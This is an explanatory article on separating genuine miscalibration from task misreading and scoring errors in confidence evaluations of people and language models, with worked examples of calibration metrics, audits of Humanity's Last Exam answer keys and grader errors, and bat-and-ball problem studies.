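# Telling genuine miscalibration apart from task misreading in confidence evaluations

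## What a confidence evaluation measures and where it can go wrong

In a confidence evaluation, respondents answer each question and give a number or phrase for how sure they are of the answer. The evaluator then compares their confidence with the share of answers that are right. Psychologists have run such tests on people since at least the 1970s. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how probable it was, from 50% to 100%, that the chosen answer was right. Across the questions, confidence was systematically higher than accuracy. Machine-learning researchers now run similar tests on language models, largely because users who cannot check an answer need some idea of how far to trust it.

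A respondent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Most published results show miscalibration, usually overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on trivia, logic, reading comprehension and life expectancy, and found a mean confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. This nine-point gap may mean that the models believe too strongly in their own answers. It can also arise if the models interpreted the questions differently than the evaluator intended, used the confidence scale in an unintended way, or gave right answers that were marked wrong. The two averages alone can't distinguish between these causes.

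### The measures, worked on one example

Suppose a respondent answers 100 questions with a mean confidence of 85%, and the grader (the person, rule or model that does the marking) marks 72 answers right. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus the share marked right, here 85 − 72 = 13 points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. To keep the arithmetic short, let the respondent use only three levels of confidence:

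| Stated confidence | Answers | Marked right | Hit rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 13 | 52% | +8 |
| 80% | 25 | 16 | 64% | +16 |
| 100% | 50 | 43 | 86% | +14 |

A calibration curve plots hit rate against stated confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, but all three of this respondent's points lie below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, ignoring sign and weighting each level by its share of the answers:

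ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |cₖ − aₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers at level k, n the total, cₖ the confidence and aₖ the hit rate. Here that gives 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.50 × 14 = 13 points. It equals the confidence gap only because all three levels err in the same direction. Real respondents use many different numbers, so evaluators group them into bins, often ten of equal width.

The Brier score works on single answers. It is the mean squared difference between confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 80% costs 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, and lower totals are better. The running example comes to 0.198. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to the self-assessments of language models:

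Brier = Σ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

with a as the overall accuracy. The opening term is reliability, a squared cousin of ECE, and despite its name a low value is good. In the example it is 0.0178. The term after the minus sign is resolution, 0.0214, which grows as the hit rates at different levels spread away from the average. The last term, uncertainty, is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 and depends only on how many answers were right. The sum is exact when every answer in a bin carries the same confidence. Otherwise it is an approximation: *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a leftover of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence in ten bins, which is not negligible beside terms of this size.

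AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The example has 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,095 of them and ties in 601, so AUROC is (1,095 + 300.5)/2,016, or 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. If the respondent lowered every confidence by 13 points, the gap would close and ECE would drop to 2.5 points, but AUROC would not change.

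### What a good ECE can conceal

ECE discards the sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy, so a respondent whose confidence was 13 points too low throughout would score the same as one whose confidence was 13 points too high. A confidence gap of zero can also hide miscalibration. For example, someone who gives 60% confidence to 50 answers and gets 40 right, then gives 84% to another 50 and gets 32 right, has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 72%, but an ECE of 20 points.

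Models can be both overconfident and underconfident within a single test. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, using official life tables for the true probability. The models were overconfident at a margin of one year, averaging 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at a margin of 20 years, averaging 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Because errors can go in both directions, Michael and colleagues report the signed gap alongside ECE, and *V-ECE* (2026) divides the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part.

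ECE can also be perfect when the confidence ratings are uninformative. If a second respondent gets the same 72 answers right and writes "72%" beside all 100, the ECE is zero. The resolution is also zero and AUROC is 0.5, because the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is 0.2016, slightly worse than the 0.198 of the respondent who was 13 points overconfident.

Calibration error can penalize a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chance of every event, and these chances are all different and between one third and two thirds. Without bins, each forecast forms its own group, whose hit rate can only be 0 or 1, so the measured error is at least one third even though every forecast was correct. A forecaster who always says 50% has only sampling error, which shrinks as events accumulate. Wider bins reduce the penalty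 but don't remove the incentive to misreport. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never raises the calibration error on any sample, for ECE, its binned versions or the other measures known before the one the paper proposes.

The same thing happens with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared two signals from small open Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions: the model's stated confidence, after rescaling, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed close to the average success rate, but its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064). Agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so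 an evaluator who reported only ECE would have picked the less useful signal.

### Three things that go by the name of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence that the psychological literature had conflated. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate, whatever the belief is.

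In one study, 82 students took 18 ten-question quizzes and assigned a probability to each possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. After easy quizzes, the students underestimated their own score by 0.22 questions but overplaced themselves, meaning they overrated their score relative to the other participant's, by 0.48. After hard quizzes, they overestimated their own score by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. Whether people are overconfident on hard tasks therefore depends on whether overconfidence means overestimation or overplacement. The students also showed overprecision, or too much certainty in their estimates, throughout. The ranges to which they gave 90.5% probability contained the actual score 73.1% of the time.

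A test that asks for confidence answer by answer cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. The 13-point gap in the running example therefore mixes the two. Asking the respondent to guess their total score at the end would help. If they guess 74, they have overestimated their score of 72 by only 2 points, even though their confidence on single answers added up to 85. Measuring overplacement also requires a guess about other people's scores, which the original 100 confidence reports don't provide. If the same respondent guesses that others averaged 60 when they averaged 70, overplacement is (74 − 60) − (72 − 70) = 12 points.

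### One answer, five stages

One of the hundred questions is "What is the largest desert in the world?" The respondent answers "the Sahara" with 95% confidence. The answer key has Antarctica, because geographers define a desert by how little rain or snow falls on it. The item therefore adds 0.95 points to the confidence gap, whereas it would have subtracted 0.05 if the grader had marked it right. In a test of 100 questions, each mark that changes from right to wrong raises the gap by one point, so 13 such changes are enough to produce the whole gap in the example.

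The respondent may have misread the question. If they took "desert" to mean a hot desert, the Sahara is correct and 95% confidence is, if anything, too low. Their confidence then applies to a different question from the one being marked, which usually raises the gap. A respondent who notices the ambiguity, lowers their confidence to 60% and happens to give the expected answer lowers the gap.

The next step is forming a belief. Suppose the respondent understood the question and still thought the answer was the Sahara. One wrong answer at 95% confidence is not a fault, since about one in twenty such answers should be wrong. A fault shows up only over many answers, when beliefs held at 95% confidence are wrong more or less than 5% of the time. It can therefore shift the gap between confidence and accuracy in either direction.

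The respondent also has to interpret the confidence request. Some people may use 95% to mean "fairly sure", which inflates the gap. Someone who writes 0% to mean "I am guessing" on a two-option question, where a pure guess has a 50% chance of being right, lowers it. Requests to language models are ambiguous in another way, because models sample their answers randomly and may answer differently next time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in the response just given from confidence that the model can solve the question. If a model solves a question on 60% of attempts and always says 60%, its squared error is zero when measured against its success rate. The error averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 when measured against single responses, all of it due to variation in the answers.

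Reporting a number is a separate step from having one in mind, and respondents round when they report. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the life-expectancy reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from models that reason at length before answering. Rounding up and rounding down largely cancel, except near the top of the scale, where respondents readily round 98% to 100%. Random response error, where the report differs unsystematically from the belief, can also produce a pattern that looks like bias. Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them. If those were low-confidence answers, leaving them out raised the average reported confidence.

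In the last step, scoring, a wrong answer key or an overly strict grader marks right answers wrong and increases the gap between confidence and accuracy, while a lenient grader reduces it.

### What "genuine" means, and for whom

Genuine miscalibration is the mismatch that remains when the respondent understood the task, the record shows the response as meant, and the scoring was correct. Of the five stages, it arises in the one where the respondent forms a belief. This definition assumes that the respondent has a belief separate from the reported number, which the number could express well or badly. Few evaluators would dispute that assumption for people, but whether it holds for language models is an open question.

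Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways researchers measure a model's confidence in a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it answers Fincher. Or they can present the claim as true or false and look up the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. They warn that even if such beliefs exist, all three methods may fail to track them.

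Different methods of measuring confidence often give different results. On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore depends on which measure the evaluator uses. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence.

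Token probabilities are no more reliable. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its probability. The mean score went from 0.149 to 0.732. After a bare question, it was below accuracy, indicating underconfidence, in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it was above accuracy, indicating overconfidence, in all 20. Stated confidence can also be incoherent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that when models rated four mutually exclusive options as their own answers, the ratings totaled roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how confidence was measured.

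Evidence from more capable models points the other way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 different outputs on each case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. It ranked those responses correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons for the strongest models, but did much worse for weaker ones. Stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of the hidden number. Kim and Kang's main experiments, like those of Ghosh and colleagues, used models of under ten billion parameters, so some of the disagreement among readings may be a feature of small models.

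Even if a model's confidence ratings reflect a coherent inner state, that state may be something other than an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, including in reasoning models. If a rating is a poor estimate of correctness, the model's belief is wrong and the miscalibration is genuine. If the rating instead expresses readiness to stand by the answer, the model has in effect answered a different confidence question, which is task misreading. Because the confidence gap is the same in both cases, anyone claiming that a model is genuinely overconfident has to specify which meaning of confidence they are using,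 which prompt produced the rating, and whether the rating was about one response or the model's success rate on the question.

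## Checking the answer key and the grader

Scoring is the last of the five stages, but it is the best one to check first. An evaluator can re-mark old answers without questioning the respondent again. The later checks also compare confidence with accuracy, so any mistake in the accuracy figure carries over to them. Such mistakes occur when the answer key is wrong or when the grader misjudges whether an answer agrees with the key, for instance by rejecting "1/2" where the key has "0.5".

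### How scoring errors change the gap

Let a be the respondent's true accuracy, f the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and g the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right. A grader who faithfully applies a wrong key counts here as marking wrongly. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

In the running example, the grader marked 72 of 100 answers right and mean confidence was 85%. Suppose 80 answers were actually right, but the grader rejected eight of them and accepted no wrong ones. Then a = 0.80, f = 0.10 and g = 0, which gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Scoring errors account for eight of the 13 points in the confidence gap, leaving five to account for in the other stages.

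Grading errors lower measured accuracy by af − (1 − a)g, where a is true accuracy, f is the share of right answers rejected, and g is the share of wrong answers accepted. The two kinds of error therefore offset each other. With a = 0.80 and f = 0.10, they cancel only if g reaches 0.40, which would take a very careless grader. On a hard test with a = 0.20 and the same f, they cancel when g is only 0.025. Wrongly rejected answers therefore matter most on easy tests, where there are many right answers to reject, and wrongly accepted ones matter most on hard tests. If true accuracy is 20% and the grader accepts a tenth of the wrong answers but rejects no right ones, measured accuracy is 28%, and measured overconfidence is eight points too low.

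Here is the example again with the eight rejected answers restored:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Marked right | Really right | True hit rate | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 13 | 14 | 56% | +4 |
| 80% | 25 | 16 | 18 | 72% | +8 |
| 100% | 50 | 43 | 48 | 96% | +4 |

With the scoring corrected, ECE falls from 13 points to 5, and AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.78. Bad scoring had made the respondent look too confident and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The scoring errors were concentrated at the top of the confidence scale. Five of the seven answers marked wrong at 100% confidence were right, compared with one of the twelve at 60%.

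A perfectly calibrated respondent will look miscalibrated if the grader marks a fraction f of correct answers wrong and a fraction g of wrong answers right. At confidence c, the measured hit rate is c(1 − f) + (1 − c)g. With f = 0.10 and g = 0.05, the grader marks as right about 86% of answers given at 95% confidence and 22% of answers given at 20% confidence. The calibration curve is flatter than the diagonal, which an evaluator could easily mistake for overconfidence at the high end and underconfidence at the low end.

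### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The best-studied case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89 points, and the later GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50 points. This calibration error is the root mean square of the differences between confidence and accuracy, so large differences count for more than they do in ECE. The leaderboard page, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes the early results, with errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%, as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models", an interpretation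 that depends on the answer key being right.

The organizers' method of collecting questions made wrong keys more likely. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if all the leading models of the time failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. A question with a wrong key passes this filter almost automatically, because a model that solves it won't match the key. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If, say, 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed the pool further, but the organizers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

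In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it combined human review with AI-backed analysis and found that about 29% of the answers (±3.7 points) were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key said oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid and that published tables of the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. A model that answered "radon" with 90% confidence would have been scored as badly overconfident.

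The benchmark's own team, the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, reported lower figures. Before release, it recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and passed each objection between organizers, question authors and auditors until they agreed. The team estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set. With samples of that size, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. In response to FutureHouse, the team later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%.

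Most of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the rule for counting errors. When the team counted every question that even one expert objected to, its figure rose from 18% to 25%, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The team defends the stricter rule by arguing that lone reviewers often missed something, such as a decades-old paper that settled the matter. It adds that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

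These are fair reasons for not calling the disputed answers wrong, but weaker reasons for using them to judge confidence. If only the contributor's own experiments support the answer in the key, a respondent who gives the published answer with 90% confidence has made a reasonable estimate from the available evidence, and marking it wrong is little evidence of overconfidence. An evaluator would do better to separate the disputed items and compute the gap between confidence and accuracy with and without them.

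These percentages are shares of questions, whereas f is a share of the respondent's right answers. The two agree only if the respondent does equally well on sound and faulty items, so estimating f requires regrading actual answers.

### Calibration before and after repair

Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (February 2026). The team works at Alibaba, partly in the group that builds the Qwen models. In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed the results and passed 668 items unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to faulty items, models proposed more, and in-house experts chose the final versions, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain"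 set because the reviewers could not establish whether they were sound.

The researchers then ran eight models on the text-only questions of both versions, five times per question. For seven of them, the table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error in points, using HLE's own formula:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, repaired | Share of error removed |
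|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 55 | 46 | 16% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 66 | 57 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 73 | 63 | 14% |

Correcting the grades removed between an eighth and a fifth of the calibration error. For every model, the error fell by as many points as accuracy rose, to within 1.5 points. This is roughly what should happen when a model is overconfident throughout and its grades change but its confidence doesn't.

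The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer the experts had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Grok 4.1's accuracy rose from 8.3% to 43.1%, and its calibration error fell from 83 to 47 points. Dividing each model's gain on the full exam by its gain on these questions gives about 26% in most cases, so roughly a quarter of the text-only exam had a fault that affected scoring. The rest of the 1,143 revisions presumably corrected only the worked solution, which graders don't use.

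In the same figures, f differs between models even when the key is the same. If the repaired version is right and g is zero, f is one minus the ratio of original to repaired accuracy, which is 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Grok 4.1. The faulty questions account for a larger share of the weaker models' right answers, so the original key marked a larger share of those models' right answers wrong. An evaluator who uses an f measured on one model to correct another model's gap can be off by a factor of two.

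The repairs themselves may contain errors. The repaired questions were easier than the others: GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of them correctly, against about 40% of the rest of the exam. The filter on submissions could explain this, since it screened out easy questions but could miss one whose key was wrong. But the repairs may also have shifted toward the answers models tend to give, because a repair model was given earlier model responses along with each question, and another model helped choose among the candidate corrections. If models shared a mistake and the experts didn't catch it, the mistake would now count as a right answer. Zhai and colleagues state that models never made the final decision and that agreement among them did not count as proof. Qwen3-Max also gained no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the procedure favored the team's own model. To decide between the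 two explanations, fresh experts would have to solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model output.

The protocol is also better at finding right answers marked wrong (f) than wrong answers marked right (g). It sends a question back to the experts when strong models all fail it, which is a sensible way to find the first kind of error. But when a model repeats the key's own mistake, its answer is marked correct and doesn't cause the question to be sent back. Experts did look at every item, so they could have caught these cases too.

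Corrections to the answer key don't explain all of the gain in accuracy, either. Some repairs also changed the question, and models' confidence rose somewhat when they did. Most faults in the key were plain wrong answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the questions were more varied, though in computer science nearly all were notation or formatting errors that distorted the meaning. A model that failed such a question had arguably answered a different one, which would be task misreading. The published before-and-after scores combine the effects of correcting the answers and correcting the questions.

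The biology results weakly support FutureHouse's figure of 29% over the benchmark team's 18%. Among biology and medicine items that did not pass review unchanged, the reviewers judged 38.2% of the answers wrong. If such items made up 73% of the subject, as they did of the whole exam, then about 28% of all answers in the subject were wrong. The support is weak because the proportion in biology may well differ from the overall one.

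Correcting the 689 uncertain items, which make up 28% of the exam, could reduce the measured calibration error further. Many are in engineering and the humanities, where the team did not attempt repairs, and the steady 26% ratio across models suggests that they stayed in both versions unchanged. Suppose they are all as faulty as the items the team repaired, and that fixing them would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on them by the same 38 points. Its overall accuracy would rise by another 10 or 11 points, and its calibration error would fall from 36 to about 25. Grok 4.1's calibration error would fall from 63 to about 53. On this deliberately harsh assumption, scoring and question faults would account for a little under half of GPT-5.2's original 45 points of calibration error and a little over a quarter of Grok's 73. A large part of the miscalibration on HLE would still need another explanation.

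Newer models do much better on the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Errors in the key matter more as models improve. The seven models in the table got only about half of the repaired questions right, so the old key could lower their accuracy by no more than 8 to 12 points. A model that could answer nearly all of those questions could lose around 20 points, and if it were perfectly calibrated, it would appear overconfident by the same amount.

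### Errors made by the grader

Even when the key is correct, the grader has to recognize a right answer. HLE uses a language model, o3-mini, to extract the final answer from each response and compare it with the key. Its instructions are to reject an answer if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity, apart from small margins of error on numerical problems. This strictness keeps g low but raises f. Scale AI notes that other grading models and prompts may give slightly different results on edge cases, such as how much precision is acceptable.

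The same instructions also require the grader to record a confidence of 100% when a response states none. Suppose 5 of 100 responses lack a number and the other 95 average 80%. The recorded mean is then 81%, so one point of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from responses that stated no confidence. The effect is small if omissions are rare, but an evaluator can avoid it by reporting missing values separately.

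Graders that match text make cruder mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. A program compared the answers with a list of accepted names, and the researchers then read every answer the program had marked wrong. It had rejected variants of the same name, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another case, the key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly answered eight.

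The researchers changed four of DeepSeek's marks and three of Sonnet's from wrong to right, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet. The new figures are (86 + 4)/99 and (88 + 3)/99, so both models had been marked wrong on the French fries question, and dropping it accounts for almost a percentage point of each gain. The total gains are big for a model with a true error rate near 9%. Of the 14 DeepSeek answers that the program had marked wrong, only nine were clearly wrong.

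However, the audit covered only the answers marked wrong, so it could only raise accuracy. It would have missed a model that shared the key's mistake about Connors and answered "ten". If three of DeepSeek's 86 accepted answers were wrong, its accuracy would be 87/99, or 0.879, and most of the improvement would be gone. Nobody knows whether any of them were wrong, because the researchers never estimated g. The corrected accuracies are therefore upper limits, at least on the 99 questions that remained.

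Correcting the marks doesn't always shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy. Meyer and colleagues also asked each model afterward how probable it was that its answer was right. DeepSeek's average was 77.6%, which made it underconfident by about 9 points against the original marks on the 99 questions and by 13 against the corrected marks. Restoring rejected answers raises measured accuracy, so it makes an overconfident respondent look better calibrated and an underconfident one look worse.

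Language models used as graders can fail on a larger scale. In a second test, DeepSeek wrote 100 short claims about 20 people, and Sonnet compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article without seeing DeepSeek's confidence. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted by the article. The researchers checked all 20 and overturned 15, because the article either supported the claim or didn't settle it. Without this check, an evaluator would have counted 20 false claims instead of 5. The researchers didn't check the claims that Sonnet marked as supported, so again the corrections could only lower the count of false claims.

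On TriviaQA, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine remaining errors in all three further attempts at each question. When models are used to repair answer keys, getting the same answer from one model several times is therefore poor evidence that the key is wrong, even if the model is confident.

Ghosh and colleagues, whose comparison of confidence signals appeared earlier, checked their four automatic graders before using them. One grader matched names, one judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, one checked numbers and one checked mathematical expressions. A person reviewed 200 marked outputs, about 50 from each grader, and agreed with 195 of the marks (97.5%), above the 95% threshold the researchers had set in advance. All five disagreements were correct mathematical answers that the last grader had rejected because of their formatting. Agreement for that grader was therefore only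 90%, even though the overall rate met the threshold.

Even 90% agreement understates the problem, because that rate includes wrong answers correctly marked wrong. If half of the 50 mathematical outputs were actually right, the grader rejected five of 25 right answers, which makes f 20%. Unlike the TriviaQA audit, this sample included both accepted and rejected answers, and it contained no wrong answers marked right. But the researchers sampled by type of grader, not by mark, so the number of accepted answers, and therefore the precision of any estimate of g, was left to chance.

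### An audit procedure

The auditor should not see the respondent's confidence. An auditor who sees "the Sahara" at 95% may search for a reading of the desert question that makes it right, but simply mark the same answer wrong at 55%. That would lower measured overconfidence even though the respondent hadn't changed. The evaluator should also hide the respondent's identity and the original mark, and have the auditor work out an answer before looking at the key.

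The next step is to draw random samples from the answers marked right and from those marked wrong. The samples can differ in size as long as the evaluator weights the results accordingly. If the test uses several graders or covers very different subjects, each grader or subject needs its own samples. High-confidence answers marked wrong are a good place to look for scoring errors to fix, since five of the seven in the example were scoring errors, but a bad basis for estimating f. Correcting only those five would put accuracy at 77% and leave three rejected answers uncorrected at lower confidence.

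At least two auditors should judge each answer, and the question's author should have a chance to reply. This matters because the share of disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) rose from 18% to 25% when only the rule for counting them changed. Answers the auditors can't agree on should go into a separate group.

The samples show what share of each kind of mark is mistaken, and the evaluator must convert those shares into f and g. In the running example, suppose the auditors read all 28 answers marked wrong and find that eight are right. They also read 36 of the 72 answers marked right and find one that is wrong, which suggests about two among all 72. True accuracy is then (72 − 2 + 8)/100 = 78%. Eight of the 78 right answers were marked wrong, so f is 10.3%, and two of the 22 wrong answers were marked right, so g is 9.1%. The confidence gap is 85 − 78 = 7 points, and scoring errors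 account for the other six points of the measured 13-point gap.

Finding no mistakes among the 36 would bring the gap down to 5 points, but it wouldn't prove that g is zero. If four of the 72 accepted answers were wrong, a random half would miss all four about 6% of the time. True accuracy could plausibly be as low as 76% and the gap as high as 9 points. Reading the other 36 answers would show whether g is zero.

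The evaluator should report f and g with the counts behind them, the corrected hit rate at each level of confidence, and the gap with the unresolved answers counted first as right and then as wrong. If three of the 80 answers taken as right in the original example are unresolved, the gap is 5 points when all three count as right and 8 when they all count as wrong.

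## Checking that the question itself was understood

In the running example, corrected scoring leaves 20 of the 100 answers wrong and a confidence gap of five points. Some of those 20 may be right answers to a different question. For example, a respondent who had only hot deserts in mind might answer "the Sahara" and be rightly sure of it. If three of the 20 are like this, the respondent got 83 questions right as they understood them, and the gap shrinks to two points.

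A few misreadings can account for much of the gap between confidence and accuracy, because respondents who misread a question often answer an easier one and so are more confident. Asking them to think harder about their confidence may not help, since it already fits the question they have in mind.

### The bat-and-ball problem

The most studied possible example of such a misreading is a problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. A shopper pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 and b = 0.05. The usual wrong answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

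Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who published the bat-and-ball problem in 2002, argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. In this problem, they would read "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00". The ball would then cost the remaining 10 cents of the $1.10 total, and someone 95% sure of that answer would have misread the question without being overconfident.

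*Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a model of judgment that infers people's thought processes from the pattern of their errors, suggests instead that people see the numbers and do the wrong calculation without thinking. That would explain why so many arrive at exactly the same wrong figure. These people may have read the sentence correctly but used a bad method and trusted the result, in which case their overconfidence is genuine.

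Both explanations end in the same subtraction, $1.10 minus $1.00, so the answer "10 cents" can't show which is right.

Wording alone can greatly affect how many people answer a question incorrectly. The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes a question in which gas costs $1.13 a gallon at one station, which is 5 cents less than at a second station. Students must find the price of five gallons at the second station. The answer is 5 × $1.18 = $5.90, but people are tempted to subtract when they see the word "less". College students were 16 times more likely to make a mistake with this wording than when the question said that gas at the second station cost 5 cents more, even though the arithmetic is the same.

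### Confidence on the standard and control wordings

If people replace the hard sentence with the easy one, they should be equally sure of their answers to both. Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). They gave 248 students the standard bat-and-ball problem and a control in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 and the magazine costs $2, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The standard problem was solved by 21% of the students and the control by 98%. Nearly everyone who missed the standard problem gave the tempting answer. These students were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control, so at least some of them had registered a difference between the two problems.

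Machalani, Gallant and colleagues (2020), in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University. In the replication, 50% solved the standard problem and 44% gave the tempting answer, perhaps because some students had seen such puzzles before. The drop in confidence appeared again. The difference in wording accounted for about 22% of the relevant variation in confidence, calculated from the replication's test statistic, compared with 23% in the original study.

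The effect also appears with other problems. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, used problems where a description of a person suggests one answer and the make-up of the group suggests another. Participants solved 20% of these, against 95% of versions where both clues agreed, and their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflicting problems.

However, an average drop of ten points is compatible with widespread misreading. If a fifth of the people who answer wrongly lose 50 points of confidence and the rest lose none, the average falls by ten. Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Response*, looked at individuals in two eye-tracking studies. In one study, 33% to 44% of those who answered wrongly showed some sensitivity to the conflict between the tempting answer and the wording, and in the other, 52% to 56% did. In a stricter test, researchers altered a problem so that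 the tempting answer was correct, showed it to people again, and asked whether anything had changed. Once the researchers removed giveaways such as a difference in length, 10.7% of those who had answered wrongly showed sensitivity.

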